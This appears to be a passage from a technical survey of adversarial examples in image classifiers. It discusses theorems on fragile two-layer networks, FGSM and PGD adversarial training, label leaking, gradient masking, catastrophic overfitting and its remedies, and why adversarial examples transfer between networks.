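Theorems about trained networks have appeared since 2022, but those described here cover only two layers. The proof closest to the one-step argument is in *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training* (Wang, Mianjy and colleagues, 2022). In "lazy" training, a very wide network learns its task while each hidden unit's weights move by no more than $C_0/\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of hidden units and $C_0$ is a constant. Together, these movements change the output by at most a constant, and the gradient stays large and nearly unchanged over short distances,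 so one gradient step still flips the output's sign.

The theorem covers every network within this distance of its starting weights, regardless of how it was trained, so even training on adversarial examples can't produce a robust network there.

Wang and colleagues tested this on handwritten 0s and 1s, shrunk to various sizes. Their normally trained networks all had test errors below 1%. The change needed to flip the predicted label shrank like $1/\sqrt d$ relative to the image's norm, as predicted. They then trained networks on adversarial examples while keeping the weights within a fixed distance of their initial values. With 1,000 hidden units, accuracy under attack collapsed once the perturbation exceeded about $5/\sqrt d$ of the image's norm. For full-size digits that is 18%, which is not tiny.

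The same experiments show how narrow the lazy regime is. Just beyond a distance of about $25/\sqrt m$, adversarial training produced networks that completely resisted a multi-step attack with a perturbation of 20% of the image's length. With 1,000 units, that distance is 0.8, while each unit's initial weight vector has a length of about 28, so moving the weights by 3% was enough to leave the regime the theorem covers, at least on this easy task.

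### Random weights that training never corrects

Part of a network can stay random even if training changes the rest a great deal. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, consider training data that lie exactly in a linear subspace of the input space. The training gradient for a hidden unit's weights is a combination of training images, so it has no component outside the subspace, and the weights keep their initial values in the $\ell$ directions orthogonal to it. The leftover weights on copied pixels in the experiments of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues arise in the same way.

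With high probability, the part of the input gradient that points outside the subspace has a length of at least

$$\sqrt{\frac{k}{m}\cdot\frac{\ell}{2d}}$$

where $k/m$ is the share of hidden units that are active. Melamed and colleagues report that 216 directions carry 95% of the variance in CIFAR-10. If the images lay entirely in those directions and half the units were active, the bound would be 0.48. The whole gradient of a random network with the same design has a length of about 0.71, so most of it would survive training. Real images also vary a little in the other directions, which gives training some chance to correct the weights there.

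In a second theorem, Melamed and colleagues construct a single adversarial perturbation outside the subspace that can flip the labels of many images. However, the theorem requires $\ell$ to be at least $32(m-1)\log(m^2d)$, which allows at most eight hidden units in the CIFAR-10 example. They also prove that smaller initial weights or a penalty on large weights makes the network more robust in directions outside the subspace. Both changes shrink the random remainder, much as regularisation reduced the tilt of the boundaries in Tanay and Griffin's SVMs.

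### When training prefers a fragile network

Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, show that training can create fragility by itself, whatever the initial weights. They study two-layer ReLU networks trained in infinitely small steps until the loss approaches zero. By an earlier theorem, the direction of the weights then converges to a stationary point of this problem:

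$$\min_\theta\ \tfrac12\|\theta\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad y_if_\theta(x_i)\ge1\ \text{for every training example}$$

Training therefore favours the smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 on the correct side. This would put a linear classifier's boundary as far as possible from the data, but in a network with hidden units it can put the boundary close to the data.

Their illustration has $d$ training examples. Each has the value $\sqrt d$ in its own coordinate and zero in all the others, and half of them belong to each class. Both of the following networks have one hidden unit per example and give every example a score of exactly 1 on the correct side:

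- In the robust network, each unit has weights $2x_j/d$ and a constant of −1. It responds to its own example and stays off for all the others until the input has moved by $\sqrt d/2$.
- In the fragile network, each unit has weights $x_j/d$ and no constant. These parameters are smaller, but every example now lies exactly at the point where all the other units switch on.

To fool the fragile network, the attacker adds $4/\sqrt d$ to each input coordinate that corresponds to an example in the other class. Half of the units switch on together, and the score falls from 1 to −1. The change has length 2.8 for any $d$. At $d=3{,}072$, that is 5% of the input's length, while the robust network withstands changes of up to half the input's length.

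One gradient step would fail here. Software usually sets a ReLU's slope to zero at its switching point, so the gradient at an example includes only that example's own unit. The linear approximation at that example therefore places the boundary $\sqrt d$ away, although a misclassified point lies 2.8 away. In this case the fragility comes from the function's nonlinearity.

The general theorem doesn't rely on near-linearity either, since its proof allows for units that switch on as the perturbation is added. The perturbation is a multiple of $\sum_i y_ix_i$, the sum of the training examples, each multiplied by its label. One such perturbation, with its sign reversed for one class, changes the predicted class of every training example. It depends only on the training data, so it works on every two-layer network to which this kind of training could converge, even though robust networks exist for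 the same data.

The proof requires a small training set whose examples are nearly at right angles to one another. For random points, the limit is roughly 8 examples at $d=3{,}072$ and 40 at $d=150{,}528$. A variant allows larger training sets if only a few examples have the minimum score.

In experiments with up to 1,000 inputs, Vardi and colleagues far exceeded the limit, using as many as $d^{1.5}$ examples. A single perturbation much shorter than $\sqrt d$ still flipped all the examples at or near the minimum score, at least 92% of the total. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference. The inputs and labels were random, though, so the networks had no pattern to learn and memorised their data instead.

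Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, prove a similar result for networks that do learn a pattern. Their data form clusters, each with one label, and the cluster centres are far apart and nearly at right angles to each other. The same bias toward small weights makes the trained network accurate on new examples, even if it has far more weights than training examples. It also makes the network vulnerable on those examples to a perturbation that is much shorter than $\sqrt d$ and depends only on the data distribution, although a robust network exists.

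This removes the limit on the number of training examples but limits the number of clusters. If the noise within a cluster is as large as the typical input value, the theorem's condition fails at $d=150{,}528$ even for a single cluster. If the cluster centres are exactly perpendicular and the noise is $1/\sqrt d$ per input value, the condition allows 9 clusters at $d=3{,}072$ and 309 at $d=150{,}528$, but photographs of one class vary far more than this noise level.

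## Training against one-step attacks and changing how linear a network is

If near-linearity makes networks fragile, changing how linear a network is should change how easily an attack fools it. Goodfellow and colleagues made the first comparisons of this kind in 2014, using FGSM attacks that changed each pixel of an MNIST image by at most 0.25. Their ordinary maxout network mislabelled 89.4% of the attacked digits, and they looked for models and training methods that would do better.

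### Ensembles, generative models, noise and RBF networks

An average of twelve maxout networks did no better than a single network, with an error of 91.1%. Even an attack that used the gradient of just one member raised the error to 87.9%. These results count against the idea that adversarial examples come from each network's own quirks, which would cancel out in an average over many networks. They fit the linear explanation, because an average of nearly linear functions is also nearly linear, and its gradient stays large if the members have learned similar weights.

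Another idea was that networks fail because they learn to tell digits apart without learning what a digit looks like. But the generative deep Boltzmann machine did even worse, with an error of 97.5%. Goodfellow and colleagues acknowledge that some other kind of generative training might still help.

Training on noisy digits did little to protect the network against FGSM. Its error under the attack was still 86.2% after training with 0.25 randomly added to or subtracted from each pixel, and 90.4% after training with noise drawn uniformly from −0.25 to 0.25. Random changes mostly cancel in a weighted sum, so the training noise almost never resembles the attack.

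Only the RBF network, which is far from linear, behaved differently. It mislabelled 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those wrong answers was 1.2%, compared with an average confidence of 60.6% on ordinary digits. A user could reject most of the errors by ignoring unconfident answers. Goodfellow and colleagues don't give the network's error rate on ordinary digits, so it may have mislabelled some of the attacked digits even without the attack. RBF networks also generalise poorly, because a unit that responds to one digit won't respond to a noticeably transformed copy of it.

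Goodfellow and colleagues then tried deeper networks built from RBF units and other quadratic units. Every network that was nonlinear enough to resist the attack had high error even on its training images. They concluded that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb". The evidence for this rule is weak because it comes from a handful of models and the training methods of 2014. Other researchers later trained much more robust networks with ordinary ReLUs, so using easily trained units doesn't by itself make a network vulnerable.

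### Adversarial training with FGSM

A linear classifier can't stay constant around each training image and still give different images different labels. A network with a hidden layer can, if it has enough units, but ordinary training doesn't ask for this. Goodfellow and colleagues asked for it by adding FGSM examples to the loss:

$$\tfrac12\,J(x,y)+\tfrac12\,J\big(x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x J(x,y)),\,y\big)$$

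At every training step, the algorithm attacks the current network, gives the altered image its original label, and adjusts the weights to lower both terms of the loss. Szegedy and colleagues had already trained on adversarial examples, but L-BFGS was too slow for extensive experiments. FGSM needs only one extra gradient per image.

For logistic regression, where FGSM is exact, this training lowers the worst-case loss given in the section on FGSM. That loss is the ordinary loss with $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ subtracted from the margin $ys$, which is positive when the score $s$ favours the correct label. The subtracted term resembles L1 weight decay, which adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the loss, but the two behave differently once the classifier has a large margin.

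The 100-input classifier has a margin of 2, and its weights have an L1 norm of 6. The table shows how its loss changes when all its weights and its constant are multiplied by five. The weight-decay column uses a coefficient equal to ε.

| ε | Scale of the weights | Margin after the attack | Adversarial loss | Ordinary loss plus weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | 1.4 | 0.22 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 5 | 7 | 0.001 | 3.0 |
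| 0.5 | 1 | −1 | 1.3 | 3.1 |
| 0.5 | 5 | −5 | 5.0 | 15.0 |

With a budget of 0.1, no permitted perturbation changes the predicted label, so larger weights drive the adversarial loss towards zero, though weight decay still penalises them. With a budget of 0.5, the attack succeeds, and larger weights only make the classifier more confident in its wrong answer. To resist the attack, the classifier must change the direction of its weights, which the data may not allow.

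Weight decay overestimates the damage an attacker can do even more when there are many classes, because it treats every class score as if the attacker could shift it separately. A single perturbation usually can't align with every class's weights at once. This may be why Goodfellow and colleagues could train maxout networks on FGSM examples with ε = 0.25, while an L1 coefficient a hundred times smaller was too strong.

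Adversarial training reduced the maxout network's error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Error on ordinary digits also fell slightly, from 0.94% to 0.84%, and averaged 0.78% in a larger network. The network was still overconfident when it misclassified FGSM examples, with an average confidence of 81.4%.

FGSM examples made for the original, undefended network caused an error rate of 19.6% in the adversarially trained one, slightly more than the 17.9% from examples made with that network's own gradient. This was odd, because an attacker who knows a network's weights should do better than one who doesn't. The significance of this small difference became clear only when others repeated the training on larger networks.

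### Label leaking

In *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, Kurakin and colleagues trained Inception v3 on a mixture of ordinary and adversarial ImageNet photographs. When they used FGSM for both training and testing, the network correctly labelled 88.7% of photographs altered by up to eight grey levels, but only 76.6% of ordinary ones.

They call this label leaking. FGSM computes its perturbation from the correct label, so the perturbation carries information about that label. With two classes and a linear score, for example, the perturbation added to inputs from one class is the exact negative of the one added to inputs from the other. A nonlinear network can learn to recognise the perturbation and infer the label from it.

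The effect disappeared when Kurakin and colleagues used a one-step attack aimed at the least likely class, which doesn't require the correct label. It also disappeared with multi-step attacks, probably because their perturbations are more varied. The researchers advise against testing a defence with any one-step attack that uses the correct label.

Label leaking explains little of the 2014 result. Kurakin and colleagues revisited the adversarially trained MNIST network and found at most 79 leaked labels among 10,000 test digits, less than one percentage point.

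Label leaking also doesn't explain the more serious failure. The table shows the accuracy of Inception v3 when the attacks used in both training and testing aimed at the least likely class, so labels couldn't leak in this way.

| Training | Attack | No attack | ε = 2 | ε = 4 | ε = 8 | ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | one step | 78.4% | 30.8% | 27.2% | 27.2% | 29.5% |
| One-step adversarial | one step | 77.6% | 73.5% | 74.0% | 74.5% | 73.9% |
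| Ordinary | many steps | 78.3% | 23.3% | 5.5% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| One-step adversarial | many steps | 77.4% | 29.1% | 7.5% | 3.0% | 1.5% |

The defence almost solved the problem of one-step attacks and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by less than one point. But it raised accuracy against many-step attacks at 16 grey levels by 0.8 points.

### Gradients that point the wrong way

One-step adversarial training rewards a network whenever the single step fails to raise the loss. Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, point out that a network can achieve this in two ways. It can become robust, so that no permitted perturbation raises the loss much. Or, in what is called gradient masking, it can bend its loss surface close to each image, so that adversarial examples still exist but the gradient at the image no longer leads to them.

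Tramèr and colleagues measured both Inception v3 networks, the normally trained one and the adversarially trained one, on 1,000 photographs:

| Measurement | Normally trained | One-step adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from one step, as a share of the loss from many steps | 19% | 7% |
| Cosine between the one-step and many-step perturbations | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| Average length of the gradient | 0.10 | 0.17 |

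(They write that the single step gets "within 19%" of the best loss, but the comparison makes sense only if 19% is the share it reached.)

The gradient grew longer, so the network hadn't become flat around the images. With a longer gradient, a linear approximation predicts a larger increase in loss, yet one step reached a smaller share of the attainable loss than it did in the normally trained network. Even there, the share was only a fifth, though that was enough to change most labels.

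If the bend lies close to the image, an attacker can avoid it by moving away before computing the gradient. Tramèr and colleagues used half the allowed perturbation for a step in a random direction and the other half for a step along the sign of the gradient found there. This raised the adversarially trained network's error from 26.6% to 64.8%, while two ordinary gradient steps raised it to only 58.3%. For the first step away from the image, then, a random direction worked better than the network's own gradient. Against the normally trained network, two gradient steps did better than the random start, with an error of 86.3% compared with 80.0%.

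The misleading gradients also produced weaker attacks on other networks. An undefended Inception v4 had an error of 39.2% on perturbations from the normally trained Inception v3 and 31.1% on those from the adversarially trained network. So adversarial training had made the attack generate weaker perturbations, not just made the network better at withstanding strong ones.

To counter this, they took some of the training perturbations from other networks with fixed weights, because the network in training can't weaken those perturbations. This reduced the masking. For two versions of Inception v3, a one-step attack reached 13% and 18% of the loss that a many-step attack reached, instead of 7%. But attacks that took several steps using the network's own gradients fooled it about as easily as before.

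### The same training under PGD

Mądry and colleagues describe adversarial training as one minimisation wrapped around another problem, a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta\ \text{average over }(x,y)\text{ of}\ \max_{\|r\|_\infty\le\epsilon}J(x+r,\,y)$$

The inner problem is the attack, and the outer problem adjusts the weights $\theta$. A low training loss shows that no permitted perturbation does much harm to the training images only if the attack comes close to the true maximum. FGSM and seven-step PGD were compared as the inner attack on CIFAR-10, with a budget of eight grey levels.

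| Network | Trained on | No attack | FGSM | 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| Simple | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 43.7% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

The FGSM-trained networks were more accurate on FGSM-attacked images than on ordinary ones, which suggests label leaking. Under PGD they classified every image wrongly, while the undefended networks kept accuracies of 0.8% and 3.5%. Starting FGSM from a small random step didn't reveal this weakness here, as accuracy stayed at 90.4% and 95.0%.

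In the PGD-trained networks, 20 attack steps lowered accuracy by only eight to ten points more than one step did. In the undefended networks, the gap was 27 to 29 points, and only a few images were left to fool. Training against a strong attack therefore made the networks more robust and made the tangent at each image a better guide to the worst perturbation. A simple version of the linear explanation, in which more linear networks are more fragile, would predict the opposite.

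Mądry and colleagues add that FGSM can be a reasonable attack to train against when perturbations are small, because the loss is often close enough to linear over that distance.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Training with PGD is slow because a seven-step attack needs seven extra gradients for every weight update. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, returned to FGSM to find out why it failed. They noticed that an FGSM-trained network could be robust for a while and then suddenly lose its robustness, which they called catastrophic overfitting.

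In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020), Andriushchenko and Flammarion followed the collapse through training, using a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 and a budget of 8/255. Their main measure is gradient alignment. It is the average cosine between the gradient at an image and the gradient at a random point within the budget:

$$\cos\big(\nabla_x J(x,y),\ \nabla_x J(x+\eta,y)\big)$$

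An alignment of 1 means that the gradient points the same way throughout the permitted box, and 0 means that the two gradients are at right angles. The collapse went as follows:

1. Random initial weights gave the network an alignment of about 0.85, so FGSM found close to the worst perturbation from the start.
2. For about 22 epochs (passes through the training images), training on these perturbations built real robustness. The loss under PGD was never more than 1.05 times the loss under FGSM.
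3. Around epoch 23, alignment fell from 0.95 to 0.05 within a single epoch. The FGSM step stopped landing on harmful perturbations.
4. Accuracy under FGSM jumped from 43.5% to 86.7%, and accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to zero.

After that, the training examples no longer show the network its errors, so there is little to push it back.

A one-dimensional example shows how sharp curvature can produce these numbers. Suppose an attacker can move an image any distance $t$ up to 0.1 along its FGSM direction. The table compares three formulas for the correct class's lead.

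| Lead of the correct class | Slope at the image | Lead after the full step | Lowest lead within the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.5-10t$ | −10 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| $0.5-40t+400t^2$ | −40 | 0.5 | −0.5, at $t=0.05$ |
| $0.5-t$ | −1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The straight, steep function fails under both kinds of attack. The curved function passes a one-step test because its lead recovers by the end of the step, but an attacker who stops halfway succeeds. Only the straight function with a gentle slope is robust.

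A collapsed network can behave much like the curved function. Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues (*SORA*, 2026) trained a network with FGSM at 8/255 and then attacked it with FGSM steps of many sizes. Accuracy dropped sharply for steps of 2/255 but stayed high at 6/255. They call this epsilon overfitting. The network had learned to do well at about the distance used in training, but it did badly at some smaller distances.

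The order of events supports the view that curvature is the cause. In one run, Teymourian and colleagues saw the alignment measures start to drop around batch 3,775, about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD.

The collapse can occur in a shallow network, and it can also occur without FGSM. Andriushchenko and Flammarion produced it in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters. One of the filters had become a Laplace filter, an edge detector that also amplifies fine noise. On an ordinary image, most of the ReLUs fed by this filter were off, but small random noise switched nearly half of them on and so changed the gradient completely. Setting this filter to zero raised alignment from 0.08 to 0.71. Andriushchenko and Flammarion couldn't find a single filter that caused the collapse in deep networks.

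*Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports the collapse when training uses a one-step version of DeepFool. Andriushchenko and Flammarion also saw it with two-step PGD at larger budgets. But on ImageNet, FGSM training didn't collapse at budgets of 2/255 or 4/255. The risk of collapse seems to depend on whether the attack can still follow the loss surface across its full budget.

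*Towards Understanding Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) also repairs the damage during training. It tests the network every 20 batches and, if it detects a collapse, switches to PGD for the next 20. PGD's multiple steps find errors that the single step now misses.

### Why a random start delays the collapse

Wong and colleagues found that FGSM training could work if the step began at a random point within the budget. They tested each network using 50-step PGD with ten restarts, at the training budget of 8/255.

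| Training attack | No attack | PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM from the image | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
| Same, stopped before the collapse | 71.14% | 38.86% | 8 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 minutes |
| FGSM from a random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 minutes |
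| Seven-step PGD | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 minutes |

They suggested that random starts help by making the training examples more varied, since plain FGSM only reaches corners of the permitted box. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested this by running PGD training with every perturbation moved to a corner. The network kept 50.64% accuracy under attack, against 50.48% for ordinary PGD training, so its robustness didn't depend on variety inside the box.

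Their own explanation is that a random start makes the perturbation shorter. A step of size $\alpha$ from a random point, clipped to the budget, has an average squared length of

$$n\left(-\frac{\alpha^3}{6\epsilon}+\frac{\alpha^2}{2}+\frac{\epsilon^2}{3}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of input values. Plain FGSM gives $n\epsilon^2$. For the recommended step of $1.25\epsilon$, the typical length is 0.89 times that of plain FGSM, which at a budget of 8/255 amounts to a plain step of about 7/255. For a step of $2\epsilon$, the formula gives the full length $\sqrt n\,\epsilon$, and that is the setting in which Wong and colleagues' network collapsed.

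If the length of the perturbation is what matters, a shorter FGSM step should work without random starts, and it did. With early stopping, plain FGSM training with a step of 7/255 gave 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% for training with random starts. FGSM's linear approximation of the loss is more accurate over a shorter distance, so the training examples remain effective attacks for longer during training.

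Adding random starts to FGSM training only delays its failure to larger perturbation budgets. In Andriushchenko and Flammarion's experiments, plain FGSM training worked for budgets up to 6/255. With random starts it worked up to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under attack was zero.

### Penalties that keep a network straight

If curvature causes the collapse, a penalty on curvature should prevent it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's penalty, GradAlign, adds one minus the gradient alignment to the training loss. With GradAlign, FGSM training didn't collapse at any budget they tried, up to 32/255, or in runs of up to 200 epochs. It narrowed the gap to ten-step PGD training and gave the same accuracy on ordinary images. Because the penalty requires differentiating a gradient, training took about three times as long as with plain FGSM.

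This is stronger evidence than the timing of the collapse, because Andriushchenko and Flammarion changed the network's linearity on purpose. GradAlign depends only on the gradient's direction, so it can't protect a network just by shrinking the gradient.

Earlier methods used linearity as a defence in its own right, without adversarial training:

- Curvature regularisation, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues proposed in 2018, penalises the change in the gradient between the image and a point along its FGSM direction.
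- The local linearisation method of Qin and colleagues penalises γ, the largest gap between the loss and its tangent within the budget. Finding that gap takes several gradient steps, which makes the method about as expensive as PGD training.

Both methods made networks more robust, but Andriushchenko and Flammarion judge that this kind of regularisation hasn't beaten standard adversarial training. The curvature penalty's success also doesn't clearly show that straightness helps, because the penalty measures the length of a difference between gradients, which a network can reduce either by keeping its gradients constant or by shrinking them.

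ELLE, which Rocamora, Liu and colleagues published in 2024, is a method for one-step adversarial training. It penalises the difference between the loss at a point near the image and the value obtained by interpolating linearly between the losses at two neighbouring points. This does not require differentiating a gradient. In the comparison by Teymourian and colleagues, ELLE stayed robust on difficult datasets where many one-step methods failed, but it used substantially more time or memory than the most efficient methods.

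### How large the gradient is and how constant it is

FGSM works because networks are nearly linear, yet robust networks turn out to be more linear than ordinary ones. The two findings fit together once the size of the gradient is separated from its constancy. By the definition of γ, the loss at any perturbation within the budget satisfies

$$J(x+r)\ \le\ J(x)+\epsilon\,\|\nabla_x J(x)\|_1+\gamma$$

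The middle term is the increase in loss predicted by the linear approximation, and it depends on the size of the gradient at the image. The last term accounts for the error in that approximation, which is small if the gradient hardly changes within the perturbation budget. If both terms are small, a network with a low loss at the image is sure to be robust.

A linear classifier has constant score gradients and can still be easy to fool, as in the 100-input example. A normally trained deep network is similar, since its gradient is large and constant enough for a one-step attack to succeed on most images. Training against one-step attacks can make the gradient vary more without making it small. Tramèr and colleagues measured this effect and found that the gradient grew larger while the linear approximation became less accurate. The one-step attack then fails because γ is now large, but inputs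 that cause errors remain.

GradAlign and FGSM training work together because each deals with one of the terms. While the gradient is constant, the loss on an FGSM example is close to the worst loss within the budget, so training on that example also reduces that worst loss. It does this by making the gradient small relative to the correct class's margin, as in logistic regression, where the attack subtracts $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ from the margin.

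Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the line from an input towards an adversarial example usually crosses fewer linear regions in robustly trained networks. That fits this account, although region counts are only a rough measure of constancy.

The claim that networks are "too linear" holds only in a narrower form. A large gradient makes a network vulnerable, and near-linearity lets an attacker exploit that gradient in one step. Making the network's response less linear close to the image keeps FGSM from finding the errors, but PGD can still find them.

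Nonlinearity can still help if it comes in the right place. Mądry and colleagues examined a PGD-trained MNIST network that kept more than 89% accuracy under their strongest attacks with a budget of ε = 0.3. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single non-zero weight, so the layer did little more than apply $\max(0,\alpha x-\beta)$ to each pixel. If a pixel is darker than the threshold $\beta/\alpha$ by more than ε, no change within the budget affects the output. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so the threshold can lie between the two, where there are few pixels, and the output for black pixels stays at zero throughout the budget.

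This is close to what Goodfellow and colleagues hoped to get from nonlinear models. Tramèr and colleagues caution that MNIST is peculiar, because rounding each pixel to black or white gives similar robustness without adversarial training. Pixel values in photographs are not split into near-black and near-white as they mostly are in MNIST. Mądry and colleagues also built these features into networks by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled those networks on every test image.

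### Adjusting the step, and robust accuracy in 2026

Teymourian and colleagues' method, SORA, accepts that the loss will sometimes curve and adjusts the training attack to it. Let $g$ be the gradient at the start of the step, $p$ its sign pattern and $g'$ the gradient at the end. The slope of the loss along $p$ is $\|g\|_1$ at the start and $p^\top g'$ at the end, so the ratio

$$v=\frac{p^\top g'}{\|g\|_1}$$

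is 1 if the slope hasn't changed and negative if it has reversed. If the loss is quadratic, it peaks at a distance of $\alpha/(1-v)$, where $\alpha$ is the step that produced $g'$. For the curved function in the earlier example, a full step of 0.1 reverses the slope exactly, so $v=-1$ and the formula gives 0.05. That is the point where the correct class does worst.

SORA fixes $\alpha$ in this formula at 0.02 and caps the result at twice the budget. At a budget of 8/255, it takes the largest step as long as the slope stays above about 68% of its initial value. If the slope falls to half, the step is about 10/255, and if it falls to zero, about 5/255. SORA then gives each input value a random share of that step, so that training examples don't all lie at the same distance. Ordinary one-step training already produces both gradients. SORA averages $v$ over recent batches and applies the average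 to the next one, which adds almost no computation.

On CIFAR-10, the loss stayed close enough to linear for SORA to use its largest step almost throughout training, but on PathMNIST, a set of medical images of tissue, SORA kept readjusting the step size. The table gives the accuracy of a ResNet-18 under AutoAttack with a perturbation budget of 8/255. ImageNet-100 is a 100-class subset of ImageNet. N-FGSM adds stronger random noise before the attack step, and AAER penalises training examples whose loss falls under the attack instead of rising.

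| One-step method | PathMNIST, no attack | PathMNIST, AutoAttack | ImageNet-100, no attack | ImageNet-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 36.54% | 0.42% | 15.98% | 0.00% |
| N-FGSM | 74.86% | 1.90% | 49.38% | 15.52% |
| AAER | 81.43% | 1.89% | 48.26% | 17.18% |
| SORA | 84.88% | 35.54% | 57.26% | 18.56% |

The adaptive step seems to matter most. Without it, SORA's accuracy on PathMNIST under ten-step PGD fell from 45.56% to 17.23%. Teymourian and colleagues kept each method's settings the same across datasets, which favours a method that adapts. But when they searched for better settings for the other methods, they found none that worked well on both PathMNIST and CIFAR-10.

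The ten-step figure of 45.56% is also about ten points above the AutoAttack figure for SORA, so even a multi-step attack can make a network look more robust than it is.

These results show what training with little compute achieves for a small network in 2026. Larger networks can be much more robust. The most robust ImageNet network that Melamed and colleagues attacked in 2024 kept 59.90% accuracy under AutoAttack, though the allowed changes were half as large and the images came from all 1,000 classes. Preventing the collapse has not made small networks robust on photographs. On ImageNet-100, SORA's network still loses about two thirds of its correct answers to changes of at most eight grey levels.

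## Why one network's adversarial examples fool another

An attacker who can't see inside a network can train a substitute, alter images to fool it, and often fool the original with the same images. Goodfellow and colleagues called this transfer between networks the most intriguing fact about adversarial examples and presented the linear explanation as the first account of it.

### The first transfer tests

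Szegedy and colleagues altered the MNIST training digits just enough to reduce one classifier's accuracy to zero, then tested other classifiers on the altered digits. The table shows some of the pairs of classifiers. "WD" means weight decay, and distortion is the root-mean-square change per input value.

| Made for | Tested on | Distortion | Error without attack | Error on altered digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
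| Linear, WD 0.01 | Linear, WD 0.0001 | 0.10 | 6.7% | 87.1% |
| Linear, WD 0.0001 | Linear, WD 0.01 | 0.062 | 10% | 11.7% |
| Linear, WD 0.0001 | Sigmoid, 100 units per layer | 0.062 | 0% | 2% |
| Linear, WD 1 | Sigmoid, 100 units per layer | 0.14 | 0% | 48.1% |
| Sigmoid, 100 units per layer | Linear, WD 0.0001 | 0.058 | 6.7% | 28.9% |
| Sigmoid, 200 units per layer | Sigmoid, 100 units per layer | 0.065 | 0% | 20.3% |

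Nearly all the adversarial examples made for one of the two less regularised linear classifiers fooled the other, but almost none did in the reverse direction. This is partly because the perturbations that transferred were 1.6 times as long as those that mostly did not.

The size of the perturbations doesn't fully explain why they transfer. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 made the smaller sigmoid network mislabel only 5% of digits. Perturbations made for the most strongly regularised linear classifier were less than half as large, but they caused the network to mislabel 48.1%. The network must therefore be sensitive to some of the directions in that classifier's weights. The weakly regularised classifier's perturbations had almost no effect on the same network, perhaps because they were smaller and perhaps because that classifier's weights had fitted chance features of the digits,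 as in Tanay and Griffin's SVMs.

All these classifiers had learned from the same digits, so Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 training digits in half. They trained networks A and B on one half and network C on the other. A and C had the same design, with two layers of 100 units, while B had layers of 123 and 456 units. This time they altered test digits, first by the minimum needed to cause a misclassification. They then enlarged every perturbation by about two thirds, to a distortion of 0.1.

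| Made for | Tested on | Training digits | Error, original size | Error, enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | B | same | 26.2% | 98% |
| B | A | same | 6.25% | 96% |
| A | C | different | 5.9% | 43% |
| B | C | different | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | A | different | 8.2% | 27% |
| C | B | different | 8.2% | 50% |
| Random noise | C | – | 2.4% | 2.7% |

The L-BFGS attack stops as soon as the image crosses the decision boundary of the network under attack, so a second network whose boundary is slightly farther away still classifies the image correctly. Enlarging the perturbation pushes many of the images across both boundaries, while noise of the same size has almost no effect.

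Once enlarged, the perturbations transferred far better between A and B, which shared training digits, than between A and C, which shared a design. Some of what transfers must therefore be specific to the training sample, but a large part still transfers between networks trained on completely different samples.

### A linear classifier that every network resembles

Goodfellow and colleagues explain transfer in two steps. The first is their claim that adversarial perturbations work across a broad range of directions, so a perturbation made for one network may well fool another.

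A positive dot product with the second network's gradient is a weak explanation for transfer by itself, because random noise meets that condition half the time and still fails to fool the network. In MNIST's 784 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.04 with the gradient. A fuller explanation would need a reason for two networks' gradients to be much more alike than that.

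One proposed explanation is that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. That classifier learns roughly the same weights from different samples, since otherwise it wouldn't work on new images. *Defense Against the Dark Arts* (Goodfellow, 2018) illustrates this with two logistic regressions that have similar-looking weights despite being trained on different subsets of handwritten 3s and 7s.

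If the hypothesis is right, different models should also make the same mistake on the same adversarial example. Goodfellow and colleagues made adversarial digits for a deep maxout network and gave them to a softmax classifier with no hidden layers and to an RBF network. They counted how often two models chose the same wrong digit when both were wrong:

| Models compared | Same wrong digit |
|---|---|
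| Maxout and softmax | 84.6% |
| Maxout and RBF | 54.3% |
| Softmax and RBF | 53.6% |

Across all the examples that fooled the maxout network, including those the other model got right, the softmax classifier chose the maxout network's wrong digit 54.6% of the time and the RBF network did so 16.0% of the time. Dividing these figures by the shares in the table shows that about 65% of the examples that fooled the maxout network also fooled the softmax classifier, and about 29% fooled the RBF network.

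The 84.6% agreement is high, but it's hard to say what it would be without a common linear classifier. Picking at random among the nine wrong digits would give 11% agreement. Real errors are much less evenly spread, because some digits look alike to any reasonable classifier and because networks favour certain labels. When the same researchers fed a maxout network pure noise, 45.3% of its confident answers were 5s and none were 8s.

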